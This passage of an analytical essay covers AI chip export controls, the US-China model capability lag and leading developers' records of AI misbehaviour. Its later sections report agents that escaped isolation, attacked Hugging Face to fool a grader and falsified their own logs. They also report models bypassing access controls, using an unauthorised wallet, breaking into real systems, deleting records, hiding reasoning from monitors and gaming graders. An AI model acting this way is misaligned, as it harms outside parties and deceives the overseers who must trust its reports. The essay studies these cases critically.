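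These ratios compare one year's new chips, while most of the other figures in this section compare everything sold so far. The difference is smaller than it sounds because the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, about 70% of the compute in existence at any time is less than a year old, so one year of different export policy could change the balance a great deal.

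Reaching the lower ratios would also require very large sales to China. Suppose the United States would otherwise add 100 units of compute and China 10. Lowering the ratio to 2 to 1 by diverting chips from the United States to China would take about 27 units, about a quarter of the two countries' combined supply, and would leave the United States with 73 units and China with 37. If the chips sold to China came entirely from extra production, it would take 40 units.

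Nothing like that has happened. The essay described the chip then under consideration as the best value on the market. In January 2026 Washington instead cleared the older H200, and Nvidia's sales of it have been modest. The customs data imply an advantage of about 7 to 1 in all compute sold since 2022. The ownership data, which leave out smuggling, imply at least 14 to 1. Both ratios are much closer to the Institute's smuggling scenario than to either end of its range.

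The 30 to 1 ratio is therefore best read as what perfect enforcement might achieve, and 1.7 to 1 as a warning about a policy Washington considered. Neither is the current ratio, and the leading developers' country keeps its advantage in all but the most generous scenario.

### Are the leaders fully supplied?

Even the leading American developers have fewer chips than they want. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30% by May 2026.

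The leading developers' spending on compute is stronger evidence of a shortage than anything they might say. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. A company with enough chips would not make such a deal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. OpenAI's internal forecast is that its power capacity in 2027 will be more than five times what it was in 2025.

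Designing its own chips helps Google, but one industry analyst has claimed that it couldn't get enough of them and had to buy large quantities from Nvidia. Extra money cannot quickly fix this kind of shortage. Only a few companies handle memory and packaging, and a delay at any of them holds up everybody's chips.

Electricity is a separate problem. The Carnegie Endowment reports that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are hindering new American data centres. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 CoreWeave had about 79,000 chips it could not yet switch on because their power was not due until early 2026. Across the industry, between 4 and 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then may not have been running yet, partly because servers normally take time to assemble and install.

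These shortages constrain the leaders in the sense that they change what the leaders do. But a shortage is a poor substitute for a limit, because it ends when somebody builds another factory or power station, and every leader is paying to speed up that construction.

The leaders can also pass much of the shortage on to others. They sign contracts for years of capacity, often before the data centre exists. Anthropic made such deals with Amazon and Google in April 2026, each for several gigawatts. The remaining capacity goes to the highest bidder, and few can outbid a company whose annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of the tight supply and higher prices. When the price of computing rises by 30%, a university with a fixed budget gets 23% fewer hours.

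Weaker buyers can still have more compute than before. In an example from Epoch AI, two leaders start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Everyone else's compute would still grow 2.75-fold in the first year, but the two leaders would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% after five. Long before then, they would run out of other buyers to displace, and their growth would depend on how fast the industry could make chips.

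### Where the refused chips go

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* defends the controls partly by arguing that every chip sold to a rival is one that Americans can't use. For anyone worried about misalignment, leaving more chips for Americans is a drawback, because those Americans include the leading AI developers.

Suppose that factories make 100 chips a year and Chinese buyers would have taken 20, leaving 80 for American developers. A complete ban frees the 20, and the Americans can buy

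20 ÷ 80 = 25%

more than before. Leading developers' compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, having 25% more chips puts a developer about two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

A 20% share is plausible, since Chinese customers probably bought between 10% and 20% of Nvidia's A100 chips, the best it sold before the controls began in 2022. If the share is 10%, the other buyers get 11% more chips, a gain of about a month.

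The example simplifies by treating everyone outside China as a leader, when the five largest developers use only about 40 of every 100 chips. If all buyers outside China shared the 20 freed chips in proportion to what they already had, each would still gain 25%. If the leaders outbid everyone and took all 20, they would gain 50%. If Chinese buyers still got 10 of their 20 chips through smuggling, the average gain would drop to 12.5%. The example also holds production fixed, but a chip company that expected Chinese orders might have booked more factory capacity.

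The most serious objection is that the chips may not be interchangeable. The US government has mostly let China buy older or weaker chips. If these come from an older production line or existing stock, refusing to sell them does not produce more of the newest chips. They would compete with the newest chips only if both needed the same scarce memory, packaging or factory time. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that their sales will not create this competition. If those certifications are accurate, ending the licensed sales would free very little supply for the leading developers.

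Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its older Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027. It then stopped selling them, although it still had American approval, and its forecast includes no more sales of them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Nvidia's total sales were already about $70 billion a quarter at the end of 2025, so the Chinese sales were at most about 3.5% of them. Even if Nvidia could switch all the capacity behind those Chinese sales to its newest chips, and the leaders got their proportional share, they would gain less than 4%, equivalent to about nine days.

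If Nvidia can't convert the capacity, it can still sell the Hopper chips. Old chips have held their value well enough that Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave will not retire any in 2026. Some Hopper chips may go to smaller companies that the leaders have outbid for newer ones, which would ease the shortage for those companies without helping frontier developers much.

The halt in Hopper sales therefore probably did little to speed up the leaders. The controls as a whole may have done more, since without them Chinese companies would also be bidding for the newest chips. That effect will grow if the leaders absorb most of the world's compute, because the chips China is barred from buying would then be one of the leaders' few remaining sources of extra supply.

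## Comparing models: how far behind the laggards are

The United States has at least seven times as much AI compute as China, but its best models are only a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Since 2023 the lead has never been longer than about 14 months. It would probably have been shorter without chip controls, but Chinese developers have still eventually reached each level of capability that American developers reached first.

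### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. To measure China's lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored no higher. It treats scores that differ by one point or less as equal.

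At the end of 2025, for example, the best Chinese model in the data was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with a score of 145.3. The first American model to beat that score was OpenAI's o3, which was released in April and scores 146.8, so the lag was about eight months.

Epoch AI repeated this calculation for every day since 2023 and found an average lag of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum came in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. These numbers are less precise than they look, since Qwen3-Max's true score could be anywhere from 140 to 153, and the top of that range would put it close to the best American models of the time.

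The American government does its own measurements through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, where a statistician estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

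CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to five subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by then, scored 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about twelve times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

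Other estimates of the gap for 2026 are shorter. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States. In October, DeepSeek's own researchers put that gap at about three to six months, according to *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026).

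A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean that the laggards are closer in ability. The open-weight models were four months and 8 index points behind, and in December 2025 the best Chinese model was about 9 points behind the best American one. American developers were covering those points faster. For anyone who hopes that leaders will use their lead to make AI safer, the lag in months is the measure that matters, because safety research takes time. When the frontier advances faster, the same lead in ability gives them less time for that research.

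### Why the estimates disagree

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, and by that measure it has nearly closed. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%, even though private investment in AI is 23 times as large in the United States as in China. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the figure was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

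These percentages are hard to interpret because the average gap depends heavily on which tests are included. Scores bunch together when a test is easy for everyone. DeepSeek V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but it solved 32% of the tasks on CAISI's cybersecurity test, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

The choice of tests also explains why DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about the same model. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, which developers can't easily train for. CAISI's procedure seems better, but CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, and The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda. CAISI finds the gap is widening, while the independent measurements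 The Decoder cites show it staying about the same.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, caused even sharper disagreement. In a ranking by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Results like these prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

A week later, British and American government testers published a much less flattering assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, whereas the best American models got to 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it 20 times on average.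 The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what the public could get them to do.

The estimated lag also depends on which older model is used to date a laggard's score. Models come out every few months, so the score usually falls between those of two older frontier models, and dating it by the one just above gives a different lag than dating it by the one just below. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines through each country's models. CAISI also uses trend lines, but Epoch AI's day-by-day method doesn't, so its lag estimate varies more.

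Allowing for all this, three to eight months is a reasonable summary of the lag in general ability in 2026. The lag is longer for some dangerous skills and close to zero for some popular ones.

### Who gains when algorithms improve

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nine months later, Google matched Claude's index score with a small model, Gemma 3 27B, using about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many. The estimate for Claude is speculative, but Gemma 3 also beat GPT-4's score with a ninth of the compute two years after GPT-4, a threefold saving per year.

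*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why an advantage in chips still matters as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have two effects. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a model of a given quality. The *performance effect* is that every developer can get a better model for the same investment. When laggards use the savings to reach a level that leaders have already passed, the leaders are using the same savings to go further.

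An example shows how the two effects combine. Let a developer's effective compute be *E* = *A* × *C*, where *C* is the physical compute it can afford and *A* is the efficiency of the best known algorithms. Suppose *C* is 100 for the leader, 10 for a second developer and 1 for a small one. A dangerous capability requires 300 units of effective compute. Efficiency starts at 1 and triples every year.

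After one year, *A* is 3 and the leader reaches the 300 units that the capability requires. The second developer reaches 300 units after 3.1 years, when *A* is 30. By then the leader has 3,000 units, ten times the requirement. The small developer reaches 300 units after 5.2 years.

The leader comes first because better algorithms multiply every developer's compute by the same factor, so the order stays the same. Pilz, Heim and Brown give a similar example with three developers, in which the largest investor also reaches the new capability first. Under this model, then, leaders will meet each new danger first, and others will meet it later at a lower price.

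The same reasoning gives a formula for the lag. If the leader has *R* times as much physical compute as the laggard, and effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year for both of them, then

lag in years = ln *R* / ln *G*.

Leading developers' physical compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, that makes *G* about 12. The table applies this figure to the American compute advantages discussed earlier, assuming Chinese developers' compute grows just as fast.

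| American advantage in compute | Basis | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 to 1 | Very generous exports | 3 months |
| 7 to 1 | Customs records | 9 months |
| 14 to 1 | Ownership estimates | 13 months |
| 31 to 1 | No smuggling | 17 months |

The inputs are rough, and a country's total compute only approximates what its best developer can put into one model. The exact lags matter less than how they grow with the compute advantage. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of that advantage, halving China's compute always adds about three months, however large the advantage already is. Stricter controls can add more months, but every ratio in the table gives a lag of less than two years.

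The hacking results fit the predicted order. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its own scale for dangerous capabilities. Four closed models completed the 32-step network attack before Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best two models succeeded six and seven times. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, so the access effect would soon follow.

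The order isn't guaranteed, because a laggard could find a much better algorithm and keep it secret. More compute also doesn't always produce a more capable model. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI trained Grok 3 with almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for R1, its best-known model, yet R1 scored slightly higher. DeepSeek had trained R1 to work through problems step by step before answering, which the tested version of Grok 3 did not do. An advance like that can outweigh a large difference in chips until richer developers adopt it too. OpenAI had already adopted this one several months before R1 came out.

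### How laggards catch up

Compute alone would imply a Chinese lag of 9 to 13 months, longer than most measured lags. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the ratios leave out, explain some of the difference. The rest presumably comes from good engineering and copying.

Copying is often legitimate, as when a company uses a published technique. Open weights even let a company download a competitor's finished model and build on it without paying for the original training. Nearly all the leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a Chinese company that falls behind the others can catch up quickly.

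Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is more contentious. It lets a laggard benefit from the leader's compute without owning it. The stronger model runs on chips in an American data centre and only its outputs cross the border, so export controls on chips don't restrict this.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models appeared to come from distillation campaigns, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Moonshot had denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance and credited its own improvements to the model's design (陳, 2026, *算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). Anthropic has used the issue to argue for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). It has a commercial interest in the issue as well as a safety one,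 because distillation lets competitors copy the models it sells.

Good estimates of how much each method contributes are scarce. The only one for distillation comes from the discussions at DeepSeek in October. Researchers there thought the gap could grow from three to six months now to nine months if American companies shut off distillation completely. By that estimate, distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, or by a third to two-thirds. This was an internal guess made public by The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, so it deserves little weight, though the nine-month figure happens to match the table's figure for a compute advantage of 7 to 1.

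American companies have been trying to stop distillation. Parekh writes that, according to Chinese researchers, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. These defences seem to work. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of them, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has reportedly got around the defences by switching to companies that guard their models less closely, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). If that is right, a developer blocked by some leading companies can still distil models from whichever one guards them least.

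A model that learns from the leader's answers learns mostly what the leader can already do, so distillation helps laggards follow more closely but not get ahead. This limit matters for the argument about misalignment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may be why Kimi K3 did so poorly on the hardest hacking tasks.

Chinese developers also save compute through better design. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, but cost up to 41% more on the other two.

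Chips still matter to these developers. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on chips it rented outside China. After the November 2026 rule restricted such rentals, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. People familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to a year or more.

Longer gaps between releases would add to the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last, because a company's best model falls further behind until the company replaces it. That model is three months old on average if the company releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. Moving from six-month to twelve-month gaps would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. China's overall lag would grow by less if another Chinese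 company released a good model in the meantime.

This is the best evidence so far that the controls constrain laggards. It suggests that the controls delay them rather than stop them, since Moonshot's insiders still expected the next model to arrive, perhaps in mid-2027.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people have argued about whether this delay has any value. R1 was competitive with some of the best American models, and DeepSeek had used much less compute on it than many people thought necessary. Some commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Others argued that the controls had backfired, because a shortage of chips had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient than their American rivals.

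Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that DeepSeek's savings were about what one would expect from the usual progress in algorithms, and that developers spend such savings on building a more capable model. If so, efficient algorithms make each chip more valuable, and the developer with the most chips gains the most. This is the performance effect, and Amodei thought it strengthened the case for keeping chips from China.

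The critics have a point that scarcity changes how engineers work. American developers can solve problems by using more chips, while Chinese developers often have to find another way. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts draw the same contrast and leave open which approach will produce better results.

But scarcity can encourage efficiency without leaving a developer better off overall. The controls backfired only if DeepSeek is further ahead with few chips than it would have been with many. Chinese developers don't act as if having fewer chips helps them. They rent chips abroad at great expense, buy smuggled ones and delay models when they can't get enough. Once DeepSeek published its efficient techniques, American companies could also use them, on far more chips.

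So Amodei seems to have been right about the next few years, but the critics' case is stronger over a longer period. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who say the latest restrictions reduce access in the short term but add to China's incentive to make its own advanced chips.

Amodei's argument is less comforting about misalignment. If the leading developers use every efficiency gain to build more capable models, controls that preserve their advantage in chips also make it more certain that they will build the most capable model, with whatever new dangers it brings.

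### The gap among the leaders

The leading American developers are much closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro (ProPakistani). The frontier has been rising by roughly 15 points a year, so one point represents less than a month of progress. In November, Anthropic set another record with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index.

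The order also changes often. At the end of 2025, Google led Epoch AI's index with 154, followed by OpenAI with 152 and Anthropic with 150, and the margins of error overlapped. Half a year later, Anthropic was first. It had fewer chips than Google or OpenAI, but the difference was small compared with the gap with China. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic in December 2025, which is equivalent to a lead of less than two months by the formula above.

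These comparisons cover only models that developers have released or shown to outside testers. A company may have been using a better model internally for months, and a misaligned system could do harm there before release. Published scores can't show which company is ahead internally, and with the public models this close, it could be any of the three.

Export controls don't change the gaps between the leading American developers, which weakens the hope that a longer lead over China would let them slow down. A leader that stopped for three months might well still be ahead of every Chinese developer afterward, but it would probably fall behind another American company within the first few weeks.

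## Recorded misbehaviour: whose systems have gone wrong

Capability rankings show which developer will probably reach a dangerous level first, but not whether its system will be misaligned. The public record of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes grew quickly in 2026, and most of the serious cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. That fits the third step of the argument, that a dangerous misaligned system will probably appear first at a leading developer. But these two companies also publish a lot about their own failures, which may explain some of the pattern.

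### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a task independently, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to.

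OpenAI let three outside researchers study what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned.

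The trouble began with agents whose tasks were impossible because the test's designers had unintentionally included flaws that no one could exploit in the required way. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without the required hacking. But they expected the automated grader to check their methods, so they began researching together how to deceive it. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments that might help the group. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked.

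In fact the grader made no such check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they were generally inclined to help their "peers" and because the results might be useful to everyone. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. At least 96 of about 1,300 agents also falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests aimed at the grader, but a false record would also mislead a human reader.

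Chip controls could hardly have prevented any of this, because the main model involved was an unreleased internal model that OpenAI ran on computers it was entitled to use.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed its seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The basic facts seem solid, since they come from more than 70,000 messages and files produced by the agents under investigation.

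### What the two companies have disclosed

OpenAI published six more cases in September under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). By mid-October its list had reached 19 cases, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later.

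In one case, a model looking for public data got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. Its reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It reasoned that it could use the wallet because the details were public. Its later reasoning returned to whether this was ethical and described the funds as "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports about its findings.

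Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. In all four, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did have access because an outside partner had set up the exercise wrongly.

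In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first mostly took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

Anthropic changed its mind after further experiments. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the episode and added evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and says that its pre-release tests had not indicated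 misalignment this severe.

Two of the other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it was allowed to attack, and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model stopped when it realised it was on the real internet. That may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

These incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's in some respects. Each run involved a single agent, which never tried to hide its actions or pursued anything except the exercise. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have. Its newer models do better in a simulated version of the exercise, taking a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But they did so only after stating that the exercise was a simulation, so nobody knows how well the improvement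 would carry over to real systems.

Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. Most came from Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a faulty setup can't explain everything.

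### The models nobody outside has seen

The companies' strongest models are probably the ones that matter most, and outsiders know least about them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They told her that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer think the models can be released safely. Some believe the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

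These accounts are anonymous and have no published test results behind them, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But neither company denied the main claim in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back.

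METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more reassuring. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data, and agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Both accounts can be right, because METR judged the models of mid-July, while Mills's sources spoke in November, after several months of rapid progress.

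### How training can teach a model to please its grader

One suspected cause of these incidents is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader misses some cheating, the training rewards it, and the model might learn more generally to do whatever the grader will reward.

This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to do what its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. Their team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

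They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents had the preferences the other way round. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Then both copies wrote code. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses single quotation marks and *R*₂ how often the second does, then

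*R*₁ > *R*₂

means that the model sides with the grader against the users. The researchers actually compared odds instead of simple rates, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They first tried this on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. In most cases, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. It did worst with the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests.

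Next they applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of training, all without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. The balance between users and leadership changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

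Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
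|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The 87% was close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had seen any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who tested such a model with a grader that visibly rewards honesty would see mostly honest behaviour and learn little about what the model does when nobody is scoring it.

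A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result. But the study covers only one training run, on versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, and good safety training might remove some of the effect. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the standard methods are enough, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a full score for behaving well, so the training has nothing to correct.

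The tendency grew with more reinforcement learning. This matters for chip controls because the leaders have the chips to scale up this kind of training, and are doing so very quickly to make their models more capable. The experiment suggests that being ahead doesn't protect developers from the problem and may make it harder. It doesn't show that the leaders' models are worse than Chinese ones, since Chinese developers use reinforcement learning too.

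### A record biased towards the leaders

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR found 24 of them in public documents, 21 in Anthropic's reports on its own models and three in an OpenAI blog post. Ranking developers by published incidents would therefore make Anthropic look like the most dangerous.

Anthropic publishes long reports on each new model, and the list reflects that. It has seven times as many incidents from Anthropic's models as from OpenAI's, and none from other developers', but these counts don't show how often each company's models misbehave. METR itself warns that companies may have failed to report, or even to notice, much more severe incidents.

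Finding incidents also takes work. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records and missed one of the four break-ins, and its second covered about 481 million. A developer that never runs such a search will have no incidents on record, whatever its models have done.

The public record of incidents at the leading companies is far from complete. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI said nothing for weeks about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating vastly more cases than they had described publicly, though many may prove trivial. Outside reviews often depend on the company's consent. Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and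 Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it removed nothing.

So the incidents are good evidence that leading developers' models can be seriously misaligned, but poor evidence of how they compare with other developers' models. Anthropic has reported many incidents and DeepSeek none, which is roughly what we would expect whether DeepSeek's models were safer, equally bad, or much worse with DeepSeek not looking for problems.

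### How careful are the laggards?

The better evidence on laggards comes from outsiders who test their models or grade their practices, and most of it is unflattering. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models in the comparison. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

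Those differences are large, but they mostly concern misuse rather than misalignment. The evaluation is also more than a year old and comes from the department that runs the chip controls.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. But xAI and Meta, which are American, also got a D, so the grades differ more between the three leaders and everyone else than between the two countries. The low-scoring companies also disclose less, which lowers their grades in an index like this but makes them look better in a list of incidents, because fewer of their incidents become public. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic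 loss of control.

Chinese institutions take the danger seriously in their published frameworks. The second version of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses the risk of humans losing control of AI. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that sets warning levels for several severe risks, including loss of control. Neither document binds DeepSeek or Moonshot, or shows what those companies do before they release a model.

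Direct comparisons of misalignment are much rarer, and the one in the reward-seeking study favours the Chinese model. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. On one choice of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted the OpenAI model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and Kimi's by only 2. In versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the shifts were 86 points for the OpenAI model and 15 for Kimi.

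This is weak evidence that Moonshot's training is safer, because the study's basic design describes a grader at OpenAI, and a model from another company has less incentive to satisfy that grader. But it is a reason not to assume that a developer with poor safeguards against misuse must also have the most misaligned models.

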